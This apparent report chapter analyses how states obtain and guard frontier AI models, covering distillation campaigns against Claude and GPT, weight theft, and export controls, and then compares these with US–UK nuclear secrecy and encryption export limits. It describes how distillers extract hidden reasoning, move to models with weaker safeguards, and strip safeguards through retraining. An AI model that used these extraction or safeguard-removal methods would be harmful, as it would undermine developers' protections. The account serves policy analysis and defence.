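France chose Mistral although American and Chinese companies had stronger models. The agreement came before the Pentagon's public break with Anthropic in February and the June export order, so neither event caused it. France's desire for a supplier under its own jurisdiction explains the choice better than the size of the gap between Mistral's models and the strongest ones, although Mistral still had to be good enough for the work.

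### Contract, compulsion, ownership and free download

| Means | Example | Main weakness for the state |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Pentagon agreements with four American companies, and the French agreement with Mistral | The supplier can refuse some uses |
| Legal compulsion | Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act | An unwilling company may do poor work or go to court |
| Ownership | State-owned China Telecom's open-weight model | The state's own developer may trail private ones |
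| Free download | Chinese military research with Llama and DeepSeek | The developer owes the user no support or successor |

The American government threatened compulsion but used exclusion, which takes away revenue, so a company with enough other customers can withstand it. No one has tested whether the Defense Production Act could force a developer to drop its usage terms, let alone retrain a model to stop refusing. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law is broader and requires organisations to support state intelligence work, but the procurement records do not show officials using it against an AI company. China Telecom's model is state-owned, but that is not evidence of military use.

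The value of compulsion and ownership depends heavily on how far a country's best models trail the frontier. A government can generally compel only companies within its reach, so it gets nothing better than the best model those companies can make. France, for example, could not use its own laws to obtain Claude. The value of contracts depends less on this gap, because a trailing country can buy from abroad, at the risk of being cut off.

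An army can download open models for free even if its country has no AI industry, because this option depends on the best open models available anywhere, not on how far the country's own models trail the frontier. The Pentagon could also avoid Anthropic's terms by retraining an open model to remove unwanted refusals. It would lose some capability, and because the strongest open models are Chinese, it would probably find it hard to accept one for sensitive work.

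## Efforts to stop American models from being copied

A secret model gives its country an advantage only until a rival has one as good. The rival can steal the weights, train its own model on the secret model's answers, or build an equally good one independently. In 2026, American companies and officials tried hard to stop rivals from training on American models' answers. By November these efforts seemed to have slowed some Chinese developers, but a new American limit on computing power began that month, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

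### Three ways to lose a lead

Stealing a model's weights can end a lead almost at once. But the weights alone do not give the thief the developer's staff, code or training data, so building a successor may still be hard.

Distillation gives the copier less and takes longer. The copier needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it, and cannot begin until it has access to the stronger model. The stronger model's answers are more useful if they include its intermediate reasoning, which companies now mostly hide. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) warns that the copy gains general ability, including in hacking and biology, but does not inherit the original's safeguards.

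Independent discovery is usually the slowest way for a rival to catch up, but no security measure can prevent it, and it also enables the rival to build the next model. Z.ai claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, Z.ai has an advance that it did not need to copy from an American company.

### Theft of weights

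The best-known study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. criminal syndicates and the developer's own staff;
4. ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking services;
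5. those services' highest-priority operations.

A developer at security level 3 could probably keep out a criminal gang, but not a foreign intelligence service that had made stealing the weights a priority. RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

The levels are a less reliable guide in 2026 because they assume skilled attackers are scarce. Anthropic reported in September that individuals using AI had run hacking campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. A small group may now be able to attempt attacks that RAND expected only from a large one.

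OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and said the model needed stronger safeguards even during development. It encrypted Astra's checkpoints and isolated the model more strictly, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company also tightened access controls.

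Encryption makes a stolen file useless without the key, but a model normally has to be decrypted to run, so an intruder on a server running it could still copy it. Isolation is also meant to keep Astra from attacking systems outside the company. OpenAI does not seem to have said which RAND level it meets, and outsiders cannot inspect its defences.

No American developer seems to have announced the theft of a frontier model's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, since a company might not notice a theft or might keep quiet about it.

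The US government has meanwhile dropped its one published licensing rule for model weights. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department formally repealed the 2025 Diffusion Rule, including its controls on weights, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The repeal changed little in practice because the department had not enforced the rule since May 2025. But Commerce would now need new rulemaking to restore the licensing requirement for American companies that put closed weights on foreign servers. Companies are now mostly responsible for protecting their own weights.

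### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In the autumn, news outlets reported that Anthropic had found nearly 200 million suspect exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. The company's September report gives counts for five Chinese developers that total about 190 million. The daily averages below are based on its figures and assume that "May to July" means all 92 days.

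| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals depend heavily on how long Anthropic counted each company's activity. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. Anthropic also accused SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no comparable counts for them.

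Anthropic's earlier figures were much lower. In February it attributed more than 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In June it attributed 28 million to Alibaba, according to Ofonagoro's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). Chinese developers may have copied more as the year went on, but Anthropic may also have become better at detecting copying.

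Not every exchange with Claude became training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot sometimes passed its customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as its own model's work, and saved at least some of them. Z.ai used Claude largely to clean up material it had already collected. Still, Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these companies made.

OpenAI has made a smaller and more cautious accusation. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which it published on 30 September, describes an attempt to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The company counted 16,000 suspect requests from more than 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and said it had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the effort. But it did not know whether all the users were working together, and said the attempts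 were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3. In July it told China's National Business Daily that the model's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* notes that Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, so the surge OpenAI saw eight days later cannot have helped to train the version Moonshot launched. Earlier requests might have helped. Moonshot's statement, even if true, does not rule out distillation, because a developer can both improve its architecture and train on another model's answers.

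The US government supports the companies' accusations. On 23 April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory.

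The three agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They wrote that the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and that none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

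### How far outsiders can check

Most of the evidence is in the American companies' private logs. Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that it had identified Moonshot in February from request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It had identified MiniMax partly from the timing of requests, which matched MiniMax's published product plans. This is the right kind of evidence, but Anthropic has not published enough of it for others to repeat the analysis.

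In July, independent researchers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and showed that outsiders could recover reasoning the companies meant to hide. The same attacks failed after the companies responded to the researchers' report. The tests confirmed that such copying was possible that summer, but did not establish who did it or how much they obtained.

The government's advisory may not independently confirm the companies' accusations, since the agencies could have relied on the companies' own logs. Anthropic and OpenAI would also gain if Washington restricted their Chinese competitors. Still, two rival companies and three agencies have made detailed accusations that largely agree, so Chinese developers very probably did distil American models on a large scale. There is much less public evidence for the agencies' further claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development.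 The number of exchanges doesn't show how much worse Kimi K3 would have been without them.

### Whether the defences work

Restricting who can use a model appears to work best. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, neither of which the public could use. Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's public model, Fable, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Z.ai's staff then turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, which they thought had weaker protection.

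Moonshot has reportedly made a similar change. An unnamed source told Reuters that the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One company's defences therefore protect the American lead only to the extent that other American companies' models are weaker or equally well guarded.

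Banning accounts seems to achieve less. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, reports that within hours new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic had banned. OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, but these figures don't measure how much copying it prevents.

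*Combatting adversarial distillation*, published by OpenAI on 20 November, reports the company's own tests of its newer safeguards. Automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts against the original GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have repeated the test, and real attackers may find methods that it did not include.

Even if a company hides its model's reasoning, others can still copy the answers. OpenAI trained two copies of the same model, one on a stronger model's exact reasoning and the other on the summaries and answers an ordinary user sees. The copy trained on the exact reasoning usually did better after initial training. Okdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that after further training, that copy stayed ahead only when the models could use the most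 computing power tested, and did worse than the other at lower levels. So protecting reasoning better probably slows distillation but doesn't end it.

All these defences are the companies' own. In the September advisory, the agencies suggested, but did not require, that companies also subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and have no way to know.

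### The November delays

If distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, Chinese releases should slow down when distillation becomes harder. The first evidence of a slowdown came on 26 November, in a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind. One source said better defences against distillation were part of the reason. Z.ai had then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the new computing rule might delay it until early 2027 or later.

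A delay to Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, is only a possibility so far. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace K4 would be due around January 2027. A source told Reuters that K4 could slip to about the middle of 2027 if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power. A second source said that defences against distillation had already slowed Moonshot's work, but Reuters did not report by how much.

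The computing rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Operators already providing that much must get a licence by 17 February 2027.

This threshold matters for flagship models because repeating one of the largest Chinese training runs on 750 H100s would take just over two years, by a rough calculation. Those runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, according to the October estimates given above. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them averaging 40% of that would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ a second. Smaller updates to an existing model could still be practical.

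Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution think tank in Washington told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that defences against distillation would soon affect updates to existing models, because developers use other models' answers to refine a model they have already trained. He said limits on overseas computing would mainly affect the long initial training of new flagship models. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group added that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers do. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on domestic systems.

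GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, and existing operators had another 90 days to get licences, so the rule can hardly explain the first part of the delay. The Reuters report does not support Tom's Hardware's claim that reduced access to chips caused the whole delay. Chan's distinction does not always hold, since distillation defences seem to have delayed GLM-5.5 even though it is a flagship. Ordinary technical problems could also have contributed. Developers often miss release dates, and a company might prefer to blame American restrictions.

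The computing rule is the only one of these American measures with legal force. It came four months after Kimi K3 narrowed the gap, which fits the claim that a leader tightens controls as a follower approaches. But Tom's Hardware connects the rule to a scandal over Chinese access to Nvidia's chips, which may explain the timing better. The White House had also complained about distillation in April, well before Kimi K3.

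### How many months secrecy can protect

Keeping the best American weights secret preserves whatever lead American models still have despite distillation and independent work. In mid-2026, most measured estimates of that lead were about four to seven months, although one commentator put it at a couple of weeks. At the time, Alibaba alone was averaging more than a million exchanges a day with Claude, by Anthropic's count.

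Blocking distillation also causes some delay. Distillation defences were only part of the reason Z.ai's target date for GLM-5.5 had slipped by one or two months before the computing rule made the delay worse. The nine-month gap that some people expect includes the effect of scarcer chips, so it would overstate the effect of secrecy alone.

Together these figures suggest that secrecy can protect a lead of roughly four to eight months, with defences against distillation contributing perhaps one or two of them. The estimate is rough because the months credited to those defences are based on one delayed model and a few unnamed sources, and the remainder depends on how one measures the gap. The lead might last longer for a model like Mythos 5 that very few people can use. It would be shorter if Chinese developers had as many chips as their American rivals, and a single theft could end it at any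 time.

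## Nuclear secrets between the United States and Britain, 1939–1958

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, far longer than any measured lead of American AI models over Chinese ones. During that time it stopped sharing most nuclear information with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. It resumed sharing in stages as the Soviet Union caught up. In 1958 it agreed to exchange weapon designs with Britain, which by then had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs.

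### Szilard's attempt at voluntary secrecy

In fission, discovered at the end of 1938, a uranium nucleus splits when a neutron strikes it. If each fission releases enough neutrons to cause two more, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and the eightieth step alone splits nearly half a kilogram of uranium. The number of neutrons released per fission was therefore crucial. In early 1939 only two groups were close to measuring it: Frédéric Joliot's in Paris, and one at Columbia University in New York that included Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard.

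Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, wanted to keep the answer from Nazi Germany. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes the plan that Szilard and his friends cabled to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong but agreed to go along with a majority, and two leading British physicists promised their support.

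Joliot refused to join the agreement because he believed in open science and doubted that every laboratory would comply. If someone else published first, his team might lose the credit and then the money for its work on nuclear power. He also thought the secret was already out, because an American news report had wrongly credited a group in Washington with the discovery. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to a letter in a physics journal, but Joliot's telegram cited the news report.

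On 22 April 1939 Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper led physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began to support research.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, with Europe at war. Columbia persuaded Fermi to withhold his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, but they never obtained enough of it. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That June, after the American government had declined to impose censorship, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them.

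But the lack of published research could itself reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he wrote to Stalin that these countries must be working on a bomb. The gap was easy to notice, and Time magazine reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because secrecy left so little new research to publish.

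Moscow had received warnings before Flyorov's letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* dates the first Soviet intelligence reports on the British and American work to shortly after the German invasion of June 1941. Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and the Wilson Center, an American research institute, attributes his decision to both his scientists and his spies.

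### How Britain lost its lead

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a moderate amount of uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would make an efficient explosive. A committee code-named Maud developed their idea, and by July 1941 it had set out the steps needed to build a bomb. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* calls Britain the first state to decide to acquire one. American research was less urgent and less organised at the time.

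President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but British officials believed they were ahead and were unenthusiastic. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, did not want Britain to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour. A year later the United States had begun the Manhattan Project, while Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned that British research was "a dwindling asset", and the Americans were now reluctant to share.

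Each country had resisted cooperation when it thought it was ahead, as the claim about distance from the frontier would predict. Both governments were fighting the same enemy, so fear of the other's intentions explains little of their resistance.

The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) brought British scientists into the Manhattan Project. Neither country could use the bomb against third parties, or give them information about it, without the other's consent. People working on the same research could share all their information, but information about large plants required separate arrangements. Britain also accepted that the US president would decide what commercial benefits it received after the war.

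In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full nuclear collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. According to Brown, Roosevelt told no one in his government. After his death, American officials had to ask the British for a copy of the agreement.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

After the war, the United States no longer needed British help to finish the bomb. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada signed a memorandum promising "full and effective cooperation", but they soon disagreed about what it meant. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history, records that President Truman thought the phrase covered only basic science, while Prime Minister Clement Attlee thought it included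 help with building reactors. American officials also worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946, while Congress was considering a law on atomic energy. Early versions of the bill had allowed some international exchange. Brown notes that the bill's section on "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information".

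The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material that fuels them, or using that material to generate power. The only exception was data that the new Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely release. Because the definition depends on the subject, such information is secret from the moment it exists, whereas ordinary classification requires an official to decide first that something is secret. Lawyers often call restricted data "born secret". A university physicist who worked out a better bomb on her own would have created restricted data, even if she had never seen a government document.

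A person who disclosed restricted data to injure the United States could be executed if a jury recommended it. Someone who had reason to believe that the disclosure would help a foreign country risked up to ten years in prison. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American secrecy rules, describes the Act as continuing the Manhattan Project's rigid controls in peacetime.

The Act made no exception for Britain. It also barred exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any country until Congress declared that international safeguards were working. The administration did not have to explain the Quebec Agreement's consent clause to Congress's atomic energy committee until 1947, after the Act had become law.

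The American lead gave Congress something to protect, but the spy scandal and the secrecy of the wartime agreements help explain why the law treated an ally so harshly. Britain's own nuclear ability also counted against it. *What's the Context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog, says Washington regarded Britain as the next country likely to build a bomb and saw no benefit to the United States in helping it.

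### Uranium as a bargaining tool

Attlee's ministers secretly decided on 8 January 1947 to develop a British bomb. They knew the country could not afford it, and the ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. Six weeks earlier, Attlee had written to his foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, that Britain should not let the Americans think it could not manage without them, "for we can . . . and, if necessary, will do so."

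In the short term, Britain gained more from its uranium than from its plans for a bomb. The two countries had been dividing new ore equally since July 1946. Ore piled up in Britain while American plants ran short, so the United States reopened negotiations in late 1947.

Under an arrangement of 7 January 1948, the United States received most of the ore, and Britain gave up its say over the use of the bomb. In return, the two countries agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson admits that the United States then shared less than Britain wanted. Britain had already given up the ore and had little left to bargain with.

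### From the Soviet bomb to the agreement of 1958

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and Britain asked the United States for complete collaboration, including on weapons. In February 1950 Britain arrested Klaus Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at its atomic research centre, who had confessed to giving the Soviet Union secrets from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. The narrowing gap with the Soviet Union had made cooperation more attractive, but the security scare ended the talks.

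The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951) first loosened the law by allowing the commission to give certain restricted data to other countries. The president had to approve each arrangement and inform the congressional committee. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952 but gained little influence, because the United States tested a far more powerful thermonuclear device a month later. One congressman said that exchanging atomic information with Britain would be "trading a horse for a rabbit."

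President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, thought the 1946 Act was unreasonable towards NATO allies. A policy paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs, Volume II* lists several reasons to tell the allies more. Better-informed allies could plan their own defences, might support American use of atomic weapons in a crisis, and would keep supplying uranium.

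A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 kept the ban on exchanging restricted data but allowed exceptions under section 144, as the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* show. Allies could receive information that helped them plan for nuclear war, but not important details of how to design or make a weapon's nuclear parts, so British bomb designers still had to work alone.

Churchill's government decided in July 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. Britain tested thermonuclear devices in May and June 1957, but they yielded about 0.3 and 0.2 megatons, less than their designers had hoped.

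In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and showed that its missiles were ahead of American ones. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower proposing that the two countries pool their efforts. On 25 October Eisenhower promised to ask Congress for the necessary changes to the law. Britain's first clearly successful hydrogen bomb test followed on 8 November.

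Congress changed the law on 2 July 1958, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement the next day. The agreement allows them to exchange classified information, advanced technology and materials such as plutonium, highly enriched uranium and tritium, according to the British American Security Information Council's *US-UK nuclear weapons collaboration under the Mutual Defence Agreement* (2004).

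### Whether Britain's own bombs restored its access

Attlee reasoned that the Americans would cooperate once Britain had shown that it could manage without them. The 1958 law strongly supports this view, because it allowed the United States to share weapon design information only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Within a year, Canada, France, West Germany and several other NATO countries signed more limited agreements. They faced the same Soviet threat as Britain, but none of them had tested a bomb.

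Yet Britain had tested its first bomb almost six years before the agreement and had received little in return. The timing in 1957 also counts against Attlee's view. Eisenhower's promise to change the law came after Sputnik but before Britain's successful test in November, so the test cannot have caused the promise, though it may have helped to persuade Congress.

On 24 October Eisenhower told Macmillan that about four applications were too secret to share unless the Soviets already knew of them, and that they probably knew of two. His reasoning was close to the principle of foreign availability, because keeping a secret from an ally protects very little once a rival has it.

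Britain still needed some American help, too. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017) calls the British bomb both an independent project and an offshoot of the American one, because many of its scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. After the agreement, Macmillan still wanted help with two problems. In *Letter From Strauss to Eisenhower*, Strauss understood these to be how to prevent a weapon's chain reaction from starting too early and how to make powerful weapons lighter.

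Soviet progress therefore best explains why the United States reopened the exchange when it did, and Britain's own weapons explain why only Britain received designs. The earlier openings fit this account reasonably well, since Congress loosened the law about two years after the first Soviet atomic test and again a year after the Soviet thermonuclear test of August 1953. But Eisenhower had wanted a looser law anyway, so the change of president may partly explain the second opening.

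### How much time secrecy bought

The first American test took place in July 1945, and the first Soviet one came just over four years later. Secrecy cannot account for all of that time, because the Soviet Union would have had to find uranium and build reactors even if the Americans had published everything.

Britain's experience suggests that much of the delay came from construction. Its scientists brought home detailed knowledge from the Manhattan Project, but Britain still took five years and nine months to get from its January 1947 decision to build a bomb to its first test. A better-funded programme could have gone faster. American secrecy may have delayed Britain, an ally, more than it delayed the Soviet Union, which had spies at Los Alamos.

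Brown credits Fuchs with much of the Soviet success in 1949 but does not estimate how many years he saved the Soviets. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved them one to two years. If that is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to five or six. This is an educated guess, since there is no way to test how long the Soviet programme would have taken without spies.

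### How far the comparison with AI holds

Szilard, whom writers on AI safety sometimes cite as a researcher who took responsibility for dangerous knowledge, only partly succeeded in keeping such knowledge secret. Secrecy about carbon worked because very few people could make the measurement and those who had made it agreed to keep quiet. The 1939 plan failed because one capable group refused. An American agreement to withhold AI weights would have the same weakness as long as companies such as Moonshot publish theirs.

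The United States' treatment of Britain in 1946 also resembles the June 2026 order, which cut off allies along with rivals, but that order lasted 18 days, while Britain waited twelve years for weapon designs. Nuclear weapons and AI models differ even more than the two policies do.

A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, and a government can guard the mines and plants that produce them. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, and the US government has used them as leverage much as it used nuclear material. But chips are harder to control, because companies have sold them around the world for years and the same chip can run different models.

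The 1946 Act made the US government the owner of all weapons material in the country and nearly all the plants that could make it in quantity. It also abolished patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons. By contrast, private companies built the leading American AI models and own their weights. The government has to persuade, pay or order these companies to do what it wants, and no American law makes a model's weights secret from the moment training ends.

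Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a design, but the Soviets still had to build an industry to make the bomb, and extensive spying shortened their project by perhaps a year or two. Stolen model weights are already a finished product, so theft could end an AI lead within days.

**Civilian use.** Nuclear power was still a prospect in 1946. The Act required the commission to report to Congress on any practical civilian use and wait 90 days before licensing it. Secrecy therefore cost American companies very little existing business at the time. In the terms of the earlier worked example for AI, r and K would both have been close to zero and L about 49 months, so closing would have been an easy choice. The choice is harder for an AI model with millions of paying users and a lead of a few months.

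The nearest nuclear equivalent to API access, though not a close one, is the American bombers stationed in Britain from 1948, which gave the country some protection without giving it a bomb. The British feared that the bombers would make Britain a target, and no explicit agreement governed how the Americans would use them. A country that relies on a foreign AI service similarly lacks control over it, but can use the service for its own purposes until the supplier cuts off access.

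## Encryption: secret discoveries and export limits, 1970–2000

Governments could not slow the spread of encryption by guarding materials and factories, as they could with nuclear weapons, because anyone with the right mathematics and a computer can reproduce it. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key encryption and kept it secret for almost 28 years, but American academics published the same idea within seven years of the discovery. The United States limited exports of strong encryption until 2000, when it lifted most of the limits even though its software companies still led the world.

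### The British discovery

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Before the 1970s, the sender and recipient needed the same secret key, so they had to meet or use a courier first. In public-key encryption, the recipient makes two related keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the private key unscrambles it. RSA, the best-known version, works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while finding them from their product is very hard. In a toy example, the primes are 3 and 11, and their product is 33. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To send the number 4, the sender computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient computes 31⁷, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which is the original message. An eavesdropper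 could easily factor 33 and work out the private key, but real systems use products hundreds of digits long.

In January 1970 James Ellis, an engineer at GCHQ, showed in an internal paper that encryption could in principle work without the sender needing a secret. He got the idea from an American wartime report on telephone security, whose author suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. Ellis had no practical method. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ two months earlier, found one that was essentially RSA. In 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

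Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University knew nothing of this work when they published the general idea and Williamson's method in *New Directions in Cryptography* in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then developed RSA, which Scientific American described in August 1977.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | Published in America | British lead |
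|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| A practical method using prime numbers | November 1973 | August 1977 | 3 years 9 months |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | 1974 | November 1976 | 2 to 3 years |

GCHQ seems to have made no practical use of its lead. Computers in the early 1970s were slow at the arithmetic, and armies already had couriers to deliver keys. Williamson put off writing up his method in full until August 1976, partly because he had come to doubt the whole theory. The British also missed digital signatures, which use the same mathematics to prove who sent a message. Diffie and Hellman proposed them in their paper.

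GCHQ revealed its work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis's death. By then the method had been public for 21 years, and American companies had built a business on it. In the terms of the worked example for AI, Britain's lead, L, was as long as seven years, but v, the monthly value of exclusive use, was close to zero because GCHQ had no use for the discovery. The lead was therefore worth very little to Britain.

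### Encryption as a munition

Some American officials tried to limit academic publication. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned an engineers' professional society that publishing or presenting papers on encryption might break arms export law. Hellman presented his work at a conference that October anyway. In the early 1980s the NSA settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it papers for comment before publication.

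Products were easier to control than papers. The State Department classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed an arms export licence to sell it abroad. In 1992 the government and the software industry agreed on quick approval for products that used either of two ciphers with keys of at most 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the mid-1990s, therefore offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and most foreigners one with 40-bit keys.

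A key of k bits is one of 2ᵏ possible numbers, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. The table shows how long a machine that tests a billion keys a second would take to try them all. On average, it would find the right key in half that time.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
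| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10²² years |

A 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸, or about 3 × 10²⁶, times as much work to break as a 40-bit one. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message from Netscape's export version in eight days. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours in July 1998. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. The export versions kept out casual snoopers but not an intelligence agency. This suited the NSA, which wanted to keep reading foreign messages.

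In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. The government dropped that condition at the end of 1998 and allowed stronger products for banks and some other industries. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to almost every country after a single technical review. Developers could also post publicly available source code online if they notified the government.

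Some of the weak export code remained in software after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using it, so a limit meant for foreigners also left Americans less secure.

### Why Washington gave up

The export limits became increasingly pointless as strong encryption became available outside the United States. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of them with strong ciphers. The following year, the US government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard.

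Foreigners could get strong encryption years before the US government relaxed its export rules. Clinton's 1996 order stated that exports could harm national security even when comparable products were available abroad. Foreign availability alone therefore cannot explain why the government relaxed them in 1999 and not in 1993.

In between, the industry complaining about the limits had grown. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and software companies said they were losing foreign sales. By 1999, more than 250 of the 435 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of the limits. That September, the White House announced that it would relax the limits itself, before Congress could force it to.

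The government's losses in court probably mattered less, because no court had ordered it to lift its limits on finished products, which the companies most wanted to sell. In May 1999 a federal appeals court did rule against the licensing of encryption source code, which may explain why the new rules treated published code generously.

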